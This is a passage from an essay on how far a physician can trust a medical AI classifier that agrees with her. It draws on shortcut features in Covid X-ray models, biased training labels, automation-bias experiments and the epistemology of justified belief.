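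DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features responsible. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the shoulders, and the small markers that show which side of the body is which. To find out whether these features affected the output, they edited the films. When they swapped the markers between a Covid film and a film without Covid, the classifier's odds of Covid rose about a million-fold for the film without Covid and fell about 280-fold for the Covid film. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect on either film.

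The algorithm also responded to the position of the shoulders, which tended to be at the top edge of the Covid films and slightly lower in the others. Moving one patient's shoulders to the top corners of a film without Covid raised the predicted odds of Covid about 700-fold. These results come from individual films, so the effects may not be typical in size, but the edits didn't change the patients' lungs.

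The classifiers probably did learn some genuine signs of Covid in the lungs. A separate program, trained to make films without Covid resemble Covid films, changed the lungs as well as the markers, so the films contained genuine signs that a classifier could learn. But DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the classifiers' performance.

As far as anyone knows, little harm resulted. The Allen School (2021), the three researchers' computer science school at the University of Washington, reports DeGrave's view that clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent. Doctors mostly diagnosed Covid with laboratory tests. Better data would have removed some of the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a search for tell-tale differences in sharpness and contrast between Covid films and others. The search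 found them in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

### What such a feature does to a match

Suppose an algorithm outputs "pneumonia" exactly when the patient was lying down for the X-ray. At one hospital, 95 per cent of patients with pneumonia lie down, because they are too ill to stand, and only 5 per cent of other patients do. Our physician is right about 80 per cent of films, and her errors have nothing to do with the patient's position. The algorithm agrees with her 95 per cent of the time when she is right and 5 per cent when she is wrong. With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 19, and agreement raises the probability that she is right from 0.80 to about 0.987.

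At a second hospital, half of the patients with pneumonia lie down, and so do half of those without it. Both *s* and *f* are therefore 0.5, as they would be for a coin toss, so the algorithm's agreement leaves her probability of being right at 0.80.

Now suppose she is only 70 per cent sure that her hospital is like the first one. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

*s* = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

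*f* = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185

The likelihood ratio is about 4.4, so a match raises the probability from 0.80 to about 0.946. Averaging the likelihood ratios for the two kinds of hospital would give 13.6 and a probability of 0.982, which is too high because it overlooks how many more false confirmations the second kind produces. In 1,000 films spread over the two kinds of hospital in these proportions, we would expect 37 false confirmations, 30 of them from the second kind.

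She can reduce her uncertainty by counting how often she and the algorithm agree. They would agree on about 77 per cent of films at the first hospital and 50 per cent at the second, so a hundred films should leave her in little doubt about which hospital she is in.

If she learns that the algorithm responds only to position, and that position has no connection with pneumonia at her hospital, she has a defeater. It removes the support she drew from the match and lowers her confidence from 0.946 back to 0.80.

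The same discovery has a less obvious effect at the first hospital, where position is good evidence. She can see that the patient was lying down. If she has already taken this into account, the algorithm's output rests only on evidence she has used, so their agreement adds no support for her conclusion. If she hasn't, she can now do so without the algorithm.

### Testing current models

More recent medical models can have faults similar to those of the Covid classifiers. A hospital can check for these faults in several ways, but each can miss some.

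Testing on films from other hospitals showed that the Covid classifiers relied on spurious features, but this test misses any spurious feature that is also present at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed between Covid films and others in the Spanish data too, so some of the performance that the classifier kept in Spain may have come from position. A model may pass at a second hospital because both hospitals handle their sickest patients in the same way.

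Editing the X-rays tests a suspected feature more directly. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray while keeping most of the patient's anatomy the same. The researchers added one disease at a time to X-rays with no reported abnormality, then ran four existing models on the results, including two general-purpose foundation models. In all four, adding one disease changed the predicted probabilities of the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for hernia. If a physician and such a model agree on one disease, the model may be responding to signs of another.

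The editing program also made changes that nobody had asked for. For most other conditions, 35 to 50 per cent of the films edited to show the condition also showed an enlarged heart. A model that gave a higher probability of an enlarged heart on those films may have been correct. The enlarged hearts cannot easily explain a change in the prediction for hernia, but edited films may also contain changes too subtle for a radiologist to notice. The method also tests only the features that somebody thought to edit.

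A simpler test is to replace the whole X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) put yes-or-no questions about X-rays to eight systems that anyone can download, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question whichever X-ray it received, so its agreement with a physician who concludes "yes" is no evidence that the physician is right.

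Four of the eight systems did use the film, but less than one would hope. The best general-purpose system, Gemma-4-26B, kept 78 per cent of its correct answers when the new film had the same finding as the old one, and 46 per cent when it had the opposite finding. Suppose a physician's conclusion is the same as the system's first answer, and the new film is her patient's. By these figures, the system would agree with her 78 per cent of the time if she is right and 46 per cent if she is wrong. Its agreement would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, which would raise the probability that she is right from 0.80 to only 0.87. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent, and the systems scored between 50 and 73.

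*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, three of them medical. Without any images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with them. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions held back for testing, it beat the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average.

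These results reflect as badly on the benchmarks as on the models, because the wording of the questions evidently gave many answers away. A model that can guess without the film may still use the film when it has one, but a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that it does. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they had not attached, the models confidently described them more than 60 per cent of the time. If a physician's upload fails without her noticing, a model that never received her patient's film could therefore still give an answer that convincingly matches hers. Developers have since released stronger models, but a hospital can easily repeat the test by leaving out the image.

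Breaking results down by subgroup can reveal that an algorithm depends on a spurious cue when its overall score does not. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, a lung that has collapsed because air has leaked around it, with a chest drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older classifier for this condition had an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays that showed drains and 0.770 on those that didn't. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. Patients with drains have usually been diagnosed already, so the classifier did worse on the patients for whom a second opinion would be most useful.

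Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in a classifier they built on MedCLIP, a newer model trained on X-rays and reports. Its AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is encouraging, but the drain labels were unreliable. Another program had supplied them for patients without a pneumothorax, and three of the five such films that the researchers inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain". Comparing results by feature also requires that the feature was recorded and that each group is large enough. In a second dataset, the test films from one make of scanner included only four with a pneumothorax.

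Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, but the results are easy to overinterpret. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied an image model with many small components called attention heads, each of which gives more weight to some parts of an image than to others. One head concentrated on the text in the corner in 62 per cent of 200 chest X-rays. But when they switched off the same head in a model trained for diagnosis, only 10 of the 200 predictions changed. X-rays on which the head had concentrated on the text were no more affected than the rest.

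Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other components must also carry the information about the text. That is possible, but their result would be the same if the text hardly affected the diagnoses. They removed the text from the films and measured where the head's attention went, but not whether the diagnosis changed, which is what a physician would want to know.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between a model containing information about a feature and its output depending on that information. In one experiment it describes, a researcher removed most of the information about which hospital an image came from. The AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUROC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The model had contained a lot of information about the hospital, but its detection of disease hardly depended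 on it.

Some medical image models still respond to the wrong features, to very different degrees. The recent evidence therefore does not justify trusting or distrusting these models in general, and a physician needs test results for the particular program she uses.

### What makes a correlation spurious

Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it failed to hold in new data. Other reasons were that the feature was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that relying on it was harmful (80), and that a human wouldn't use it (53). Some papers gave more than one reason.

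These definitions can conflict. The brightness of the night and the range of the tides are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. But it is stable, and Bell and Wang point out that someone could use the brightness of the night to predict the tides fairly well.

When a physician wants to know how strongly a match supports her conclusion, the stability of the correlation matters more than whether it is causal. The values of *s* and *f* depend on whether the feature is correlated with the disease among her patients, which can happen without either causing the other. Knowing the cause of the correlation still helps her predict when it is likely to fail. For example, if patients with pneumonia lie down because they are too weak to stand, she can expect the correlation to weaken in a ward where everybody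 is in bed.

However, no correlation is stable under all conditions, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers who demand stability rarely specify which conditions they mean.

Whether an algorithm uses the same features as people is a weaker test of whether those features are genuine indicators. Image classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape, but texture can still be informative. Suppose an algorithm responds to a faint pattern at the edge of the lung that radiologists have never noticed. If pneumonia produces this pattern in every hospital and with every machine, the pattern is a genuine indicator. Agreement may even support the physician's conclusion more than if the algorithm had used the white patch, because the physician didn't already have this evidence.

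A familiar indicator may add nothing to what a physician already knows. DeGrave gives the example of a system that judges from an X-ray that the patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have Covid. The inference is not wrong in itself, but a physician would expect the result to reflect signs of the disease. She already knows the patient's age, so she may count it twice.

When an indicator is unfamiliar, people need some other reason to believe that it is connected with the disease. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about. In one of Sullivan's examples, a skin cancer classifier is opaque, but doctors have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer. Sullivan contrasts it with a classifier that supposedly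 identifies people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, where the evidence for a connection is weak.

Whether a feature is spurious doesn't depend on what people have found out about it, but link uncertainty does. The faint pattern at the edge of the lung could be a genuine indicator and still have high link uncertainty until somebody studied it. A physician would be right to give little weight to a match in the meantime. A complete description of the algorithm's weights would not be enough to reduce the uncertainty, so researchers would have to study the disease, for instance by comparing the pattern with tissue samples.

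### A true conclusion that is right by luck

The hardest case for a theory of agreement is the first hospital, where the algorithm responds to position and position predicts pneumonia well. Suppose the physician concludes "pneumonia", the algorithm agrees, and the patient does have pneumonia. Conclusions that the algorithm agrees with in this way are correct about 99 per cent of the time, so it is hard to say what else hers would need to be justified.

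Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that someone who simply believes the output of a reliable classifier may lack knowledge. In the paper's example, a Covid classifier is reliable but depends partly on the space above the patient's shoulders. A belief based on its output can be justified and true, but its truth depends too much on luck for the belief to count as knowledge.

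Philosophers have discussed beliefs of this kind since 1963, when Edmund Gettier argued that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, somebody looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14, and it happens to be 8:14. Their belief is true, and they have good reason for it, since clocks are usually right. But they don't know the time, because the clock would have shown 8:14 whatever the time was.

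Vandenburgh notes that reading a clock is a good method that happened to be used on a broken clock, whereas the classifier's method itself depends on luck. This makes the classifier more like purely statistical evidence. Suppose a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence about who owned it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the buses in the city. Blaming Blue Bus would be right in four out of five such cases, but most people think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on this evidence, because the statistic has no direct connection with the crash.

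Vandenburgh uses a condition called safety to explain these judgements. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in all similar situations in which the person would still hold it. The belief about the clock is unsafe because it would have been false a minute later. The classifier's outputs are unsafe if a patient with healthy lungs could easily have had their shoulders in the same place. The films edited by DeGrave and colleagues show what would happen in such situations.

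Safety also depends on where the algorithm is used. Vandenburgh imagines a classifier that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. The classifier's Covid diagnoses may be safe where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same diagnosis.

A physician might reply that she doesn't need knowledge. Doctors often have to act on probabilities, and a 99 per cent chance of pneumonia is a good reason to prescribe antibiotics, whatever the algorithm responded to. Vandenburgh answers that we need knowledge before we can stop inquiring and act, so in the bus case the court should look for a witness. This requirement seems too strict for medicine, where waiting can be dangerous, but it gives the physician a reason to order another test when one is cheap and quick.

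A second difficulty is deciding which situations are similar enough to count. Vandenburgh shows that comparing images point by point is not enough to decide this. Moving a patient a few centimetres alters most of the image but hardly changes the situation. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's film with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the two images would be identical even though the situations were very different.

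Vandenburgh's argument is about people who rely on the algorithm alone, and the problem is less serious when a physician independently agrees with the output. If the patient had been lying down with healthy lungs, the algorithm would still have output "pneumonia", but the physician would usually have seen that the lungs were clear and disagreed. The safety of the physician's conclusion therefore depends mostly on her own reading. If she had only a hunch, she would be little safer than someone who trusted the algorithm outright.

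The safety condition also shows why a physician shouldn't treat every irrelevant feature as a defeater. Vandenburgh describes a toy program that must report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number *y*, either 0 or 1. The program calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and outputs 1 if *z* is above 0.5. When both inputs are 1, an analysis would correctly show that *y* contributed to *z*, but the output always equals *x*, whatever *y* is. Similarly, a heat map that highlights the shoulders gives her reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the output would have been different if the patient had been in another position.

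### Which cases to count

A reliabilist can accept everything Vandenburgh says about knowledge and still hold that the belief is justified. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) argues that an algorithm need only be reliable on cases similar to the one in question, provided that this reliability is not accidental.

If we counted every possible input, almost every image classifier would be unreliable, because most possible images are meaningless static. Counting only realistic images doesn't help much. In one experiment, a classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97 per cent of possible poses, labelling an overturned fire engine a bobsled, for example. Yet people can surely have justified beliefs based on such a program's output for an ordinary photograph. If so, the range of cases that matters must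 be smaller.

Buijsman thinks that the range of all normal cases can also be too wide. Programs that classified people's gender from photographs were once about 99 per cent accurate for white men and as little as 65.3 per cent accurate for another group. All of these faces are normal cases, but an average over them would understate how reliable the program is for a white man and overstate it for many other people. Buijsman therefore recommends counting cases where the input is similar and where the output, or the correct answer, is similar too.

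Someone could choose a small range to produce the desired result. Adding two numbers gives the right answer to 2 × 2, but it is not a reliable way to multiply. Success can also be a matter of luck over a larger range. Philosophers imagine a district full of fake barns, where only the real barns happen to be yellow. A newcomer who takes every yellow building for a barn will always be right in that district, but only by chance. Buijsman therefore requires that the reliability not be accidental. A classifier can meet this requirement if it was trained on similar cases, although Buijsman leaves a full account to future work.

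It is unclear what this implies for the classifier that responds to position. If engineers trained it at the first hospital, its success there is no accident, and it classifies 95 per cent of the patients there correctly. But a patient with the same lungs who stood up for the X-ray would also be a similar case. If we count each patient once lying down and once standing, the classifier is right only half the time. Buijsman's measure of similarity does not depend on how often a case comes up, which favours counting both positions. However, it includes only plausible changes to the input, and it may not be plausible that a very ill patient could stand.

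The physician should count patients as they arrive at her hospital to find the probability that her conclusion is right when the algorithm agrees with it. She should also ask what would happen if the same patients were in a different position, to find out whether that probability will hold if the hospital's routine changes.

The physician must also avoid averaging the algorithm's reliability across groups of patients for whom it performs very differently. Suppose it is 95 per cent reliable on 900 films that resemble its training data and 50 per cent reliable on another 100. The physician reads 80 per cent of the films in each group correctly, and within each group her errors and the algorithm's are independent.

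| | Similar to training data | Other films | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of films | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Matches on a right answer | 684 | 40 | 724 |
| Matches on a wrong answer | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Share of matches that are right | 98.7% | 80% | 97.4% |

The algorithm's overall reliability is 90.5 per cent, and more than 97 per cent of all matches are right. But in the group of 100, a match leaves the probability that the physician is right unchanged at 0.80. This group accounts for only 50 of the 743 matches but more than half of the false confirmations. If the physician relies on the 97 per cent figure, she will expect one or two false confirmations among those 50 matches, when there will be about ten. She should disregard the algorithm's agreement on these films if she can recognise them.

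Narrower groups give more relevant figures but less data. The physician makes only 20 errors on the 100 films, too few for a good estimate of *f*. The hospital could collect more such films only if somebody had already noticed what they have in common.

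## When the algorithm repeats the person's bias

A classifier that responds to a mark in the corner of the film has learned a quirk of how one hospital runs its machines. Algorithms can also learn errors from people. If physicians have long overlooked an illness in one group of patients, an algorithm trained on their records is likely to overlook it too, and it will then agree with the next physician who misses it.

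An algorithm picks up human bias most directly through its training labels, as with the radiologists who mistook a harmless scar for pneumonia. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) points out that medical training data usually come from past human decisions, such as who needed a certain test.

Bias can also enter through the choice of whom to examine. If physicians seldom send women with chest pain for a scan, few of the training scans will show a woman with heart disease. The training procedure reduces the total error, and getting a rare kind of patient right reduces that total only slightly.

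Developers sometimes have no data on what they want to know, so they use a proxy. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that such a proxy may reflect who has access to care rather than who is ill. The review also notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, have given systematically biased readings across racial groups. An algorithm that receives a biased reading will make the same mistake as a physician who relies on it.

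Agreement that arises in these ways looks like independent support, because the algorithm was built by people who don't know the physician and it has no feelings about any group of patients. Vicente and Matute note that people tend to see algorithms as objective and impartial. A physician who worries that she underestimates illness in one group may therefore find a match especially reassuring, even though the output derives from the judgements of people who also underestimated it. Recording her answer first and hiding it from the algorithm will not help, because the bias was present in both her judgement and the algorithm before the patient arrived.

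### Forty patients the records call healthy

Suppose 100 patients in one group are ill, but past records mark only 60 of them as ill. The other 40 had symptoms that earlier physicians didn't take seriously. The physician trained under those colleagues, and the algorithm learned from their records. Both classify 60 patients as ill and the other 40 as healthy. They agree about all 100, but in 40 cases their agreement appears to support a wrong diagnosis.

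The next table adds 100 healthy patients from the same group, whom the records, the physician and the algorithm all correctly label as healthy. It also includes a second algorithm, which detects the illness perfectly.

| | Checked against the records | Checked against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's correct answers | 200 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Biased algorithm's correct answers | 200 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
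| Their matches on "healthy" that are right | 140 of 140 | 100 of 140 |
| Perfect algorithm's correct answers | 160 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The biased algorithm agrees with the physician whether she is right or wrong, so *s* and *f* are both 1 and a match is no evidence that she is right. When she concludes "healthy", her chance of being right is 71 per cent both before and after she sees the output. But an auditor who checked her and the algorithm against the records would find no errors by either, and so would have no wrong answers from which to estimate *f*.

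Accuracy measured against biased records therefore cannot show that agreement is good evidence. It can also lead a hospital to buy the wrong product. The perfect algorithm scores only 80 per cent against the records because they wrongly count 40 of the patients it flags as false alarms. Another 10,000 records of the same kind would make these figures more precise but no more correct.

The hospital needs answers from another source, such as a laboratory test. It must also test patients whom everyone calls healthy, as with the head scans that nobody reviewed. If it tested a random 50 of the 140, it would expect to find about 14 who were ill. If it tested only patients someone suspected were ill, the records would again list the 40 who are ill as healthy, and the next algorithm would learn from those records.

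The biased algorithm could still be useful to a physician who doesn't share its bias. Suppose she trained elsewhere, is right about 80 per cent of ill patients and 80 per cent of healthy ones, and makes errors unrelated to the symptoms that her colleagues dismiss. Out of 100 healthy and 100 ill patients, she labels 80 of the healthy ones and 20 of the ill ones healthy. The algorithm gives the same label to all 80 of those healthy patients but, on average, to only 8 of those 20 ill ones, so a match raises the probability that she is right from 0.80 to about 0.91. If both label a patient ill, she is certain to be right, because this algorithm never labels a healthy patient ill.

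### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one. US senator Ron Wyden (2024) named its developer as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. The algorithm based each patient's risk score on the predicted cost of their care. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients' scores were too low.

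The study compared scores with health records for almost 50,000 patients, 6,079 of them Black. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Black patients in the very-high-risk category had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

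An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem because, as with the 40 patients, the standard of correctness contained the bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* observes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional check of the measure's validity.

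Suppose a nurse decides that a Black patient needs no extra help because he rarely comes to the clinic. The algorithm also gives him a low score, because his few visits keep his costs low. They agree, but both conclusions rest on his few visits, which are a result of poor access to care rather than good health.

According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the researchers acknowledged that their study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and they later developed a fairer and more accurate version. The 2025 study of biased datasets tested AEquity, a method for catching a bad stand-in earlier, on the same problem. Its researchers used data from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, to compare three measures an algorithm could predict: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. They report that the method can identify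 the least biased choice from a sample of this size, but somebody still has to think of the better measure and have data on it.

A 2024 US federal rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids covered health providers from discriminating by race, sex, age or disability through such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure those characteristics. A provider could make those efforts and still miss a program that predicts costs from past bills, because the program might have no such input, but the general ban would still apply.

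In October 2025 a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed in its *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) that the rest of the rule remains in force, and has said it will keep enforcing the protections on race. However, Runquist (2026) warns in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that health systems are adopting AI faster than the governance needed to detect such disparities.

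### Sexual orientation and photographs of faces

In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a classifier could tell from photographs of faces whether people were gay or straight more accurately than human judges could. Sullivan's example of high link uncertainty was a classifier of this kind. Wang and Kosinski proposed a link, the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that exposure to hormones in the womb influences both the face and sexual orientation. In a passage that The Conversation quotes, they wrote that their results gave "strong support" to this theory.

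Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that the classifier and the human judges could both have been using grooming and presentation, such as make-up and glasses. According to the summary in Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*, their main evidence was that answers to a handful of yes-or-no questions about how people present themselves could predict sexual orientation almost as well as the software. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) argued more broadly in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* that studies of this sort strip the context from something intrinsically social.

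The result with the yes-or-no questions undermines the biological explanation. If grooming alone could produce nearly the same accuracy, the classifier's accuracy is little evidence about hormones. The classifier may still have used the shape of the face, since two different sets of cues can be about equally accurate.

Wang and Kosinski defended the study as a warning about privacy. They said that they had examined existing face-recognition technology, and that the study's limits, such as including only white people who described themselves as gay or straight, did not affect the warning. This defence is compatible with much of the criticism, because a hostile government could misuse a classifier that worked from haircuts as easily as one that worked from jawlines.

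The dispute matters more to someone who wants support for a guess. Suppose an acquaintance concludes from a man's haircut and glasses that he is gay, and the classifier agrees. If the classifier also responded to the haircut and glasses, it used nearly the same evidence as the acquaintance, so its agreement adds almost nothing. Both would have judged a straight man with the same haircut and glasses to be gay. An acquaintance who believed the classifier measured biology would think science had confirmed the guess, when the classifier had only repeated the stereotype behind it.

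### People who learn an algorithm's bias

Bias can also pass from an algorithm to a person. In the first of three experiments, Vicente and Matute asked 169 psychology students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained 2,500 dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. About half the students also saw recommendations from a supposed AI. These were right for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for all ten in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark. On those ten pictures, students who saw the recommendations made 2.21 errors on average, and the others made 0.69.

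The students made almost no errors on the other 50 pictures, so only about 4 per cent of the assisted students' matches with the AI were false confirmations overall. But every match on the ten critical pictures was a false confirmation.

In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online did the same task and then classified 25 more pictures without recommendations. Those who had worked with the AI got 18 per cent of the critical pictures wrong in this later phase, compared with 5 per cent for the others. Both groups also classified five new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Those who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.91 of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.15 for the others.

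In the third experiment, Vicente and Matute tested whether practising alone first would protect people, and found that it did not. Participants who began without the AI got 7 per cent of the critical pictures wrong, and this rose to 37 per cent once the recommendations appeared. Those who began with the AI got 37 per cent wrong, and 33 per cent after it was switched off, a difference that was not significant. About four in five participants said they had noticed mistakes in the recommendations.

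These results show why recording an answer before seeing the algorithm's output cannot undo the algorithm's earlier influence. The participants' later, unaided answers would still have matched the AI's recommendations on a third of the critical pictures, and both would have been wrong each time. A physician who has used the same program for a year may also repeat its errors when working unaided. However, the participants were students and online workers diagnosing an invented disease, and an experienced physician has other knowledge to check a program's output against.

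Vicente and Matute (2026) then tested warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. They told one group of students that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80 per cent were correct, and gave a third no figure. With the AI's help, the groups got 13, 20 and 29 per cent of the critical pictures wrong, respectively. The only significant difference was between the first and third groups, in the second half of the assisted phase. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors, from about 30 to 17 per cent while people had the AI's help.

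The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the general warning and added a group who never used the AI:

| Group | Errors on critical pictures with AI on | Errors after AI switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| Used AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Never used AI | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning made hardly any difference while people could see the recommendations. Vicente and Matute conclude that it reduced the AI's influence afterwards, because the warned group's later errors no longer differed significantly from those of people who had never used the AI. But they did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's errors either, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is only suggestive. A physician who has been warned that a program may be biased may still be influenced by its bias.

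### What the bias does to a match

An algorithm that labels every patient in a group healthy is biased and inaccurate. Its agreement doesn't support the human conclusion, as with the program that output "no pneumonia" for every film.

Many biased algorithms are accurate on average and wrong mainly about one group. From 2013, American guidelines told doctors to estimate patients' risk of heart disease with an equation based on studies that enrolled people between 1968 and 1990. According to a physician's 2026 article in Undark, *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the equation used race as a risk factor, often over- or underestimated the risk in certain populations, and was less accurate for women and poorer patients. A doctor who had used it for ten years might well come to share its errors about those patients, but her agreement with it about other patients would still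 be good evidence that she was right. In 2026, new guidelines replaced it with equations called PREVENT, which researchers developed using data on 6 million people.

PREVENT doesn't use race, but it uses the patient's zip code. Heart disease is more common in some areas than in others, so the equations raise or lower a patient's estimated risk partly because of where he lives. If the generalisation is accurate, using it is not a bias in the sense of a systematic error. But it may be wrong about him, and some people object to judging him by his neighbours at all.

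### Whether moral stakes raise the evidence a belief needs

Suppose that 80 per cent of patients from one district who miss two appointments have stopped taking their tablets. A physician concludes that one such patient has stopped, and an algorithm agrees. If both rely only on the district and the missed appointments, their agreement leaves the probability that she is right at 80 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether that is high enough to justify her belief.

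Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, describe forming a belief about an individual from a generalisation about a group as profiling. Some philosophers hold that the moral stakes of such a belief affect how much evidence it needs, a view known as moral encroachment. On this view, a probability of 80 per cent might be enough to believe that a parcel will arrive late, but not that a patient is neglecting his treatment and perhaps lying about it.

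One argument for taking moral stakes into account comes from Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, who hold that a belief can wrong someone even if the believer never voices it or acts on it. They reason that people owe apologies only to those they have wronged, and that someone with a prejudiced belief about another person does seem to owe them an apology. If so, people have a moral reason to be careful about what they believe, as well as what they do.

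Their opponents, whom Ma and Valton call purists, deny that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. The evidence about the tablets is equally strong whether or not a mistake would insult the patient. A purist can accept that the physician should ask him before she changes his prescription, because the stakes affect what she may do. A purist can also explain the apology differently, by pointing out that prejudiced people usually ignore evidence, so their beliefs are already unjustified without any appeal to morality.

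That reply works less well when the generalisation is accurate and the believer has weighed it carefully. A patient who takes every tablet may still feel wronged when he learns what his doctor assumed. Purists can say that the feeling is understandable but mistaken, and it is hard to see what would settle the matter. Ma and Valton observe that Basu and Schroeder's arguments seem to rest on intuitions, and report that their own intuitions conflict.

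Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and 3 to Vernon Prater, a White man with two armed robberies and an attempted one. One author thinks that the prediction in itself wronged Borden. The other doubts that it would have wronged her if nobody had acted on it or made it known. But the case is a poor test of moral encroachment, because a purist can object to the score simply because it was a bad prediction.

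Whichever side is right, moral stakes don't change *s* or *f*, so they cannot make a match stronger or weaker evidence. They can only change how probable a conclusion must be before the physician may believe it. If she needs 95 per cent and has 80, no number of algorithms that rely on the same two facts will raise the probability enough, but a pharmacy record showing whether this patient collected his tablets might. A purist would also want her to check the record before acting, but would let her believe the conclusion in the meantime if 80 per cent is enough for other beliefs.

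Doctors routinely profile patients by age and sex, and Ma and Valton note that people have often assumed this is permissible. Moral encroachment offers one explanation. When a physician believes that a man of 75 probably has narrowed arteries, the belief usually leads to more care, and if she is wrong, the harm is little more than an unnecessary test. If she relied on his age to conclude that he would not benefit from surgery, a mistake could kill him, so on this view she would need stronger evidence about him in particular.

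## How the match becomes the person's own reason, and what the person must know

A match can make a conclusion probable enough to believe without justifying a physician's belief in it, because she may believe it for some other reason. Suppose she has only a hunch that a patient has pneumonia, with a 0.5 chance of being right. If an algorithm that is 90 per cent reliable independently agrees, that chance rises to 0.9, but whether her belief is better justified depends on how she uses the output.

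She can stop relying on the hunch and believe that the patient has pneumonia because the algorithm's output was "pneumonia", which is a good ground for her belief. A physician who had read the film carefully could instead keep her reading as a ground and add the output to it. If she is right about 80 per cent of films and her errors are independent of the algorithm's, the two grounds together support a confidence of 0.973, more than either supports alone.

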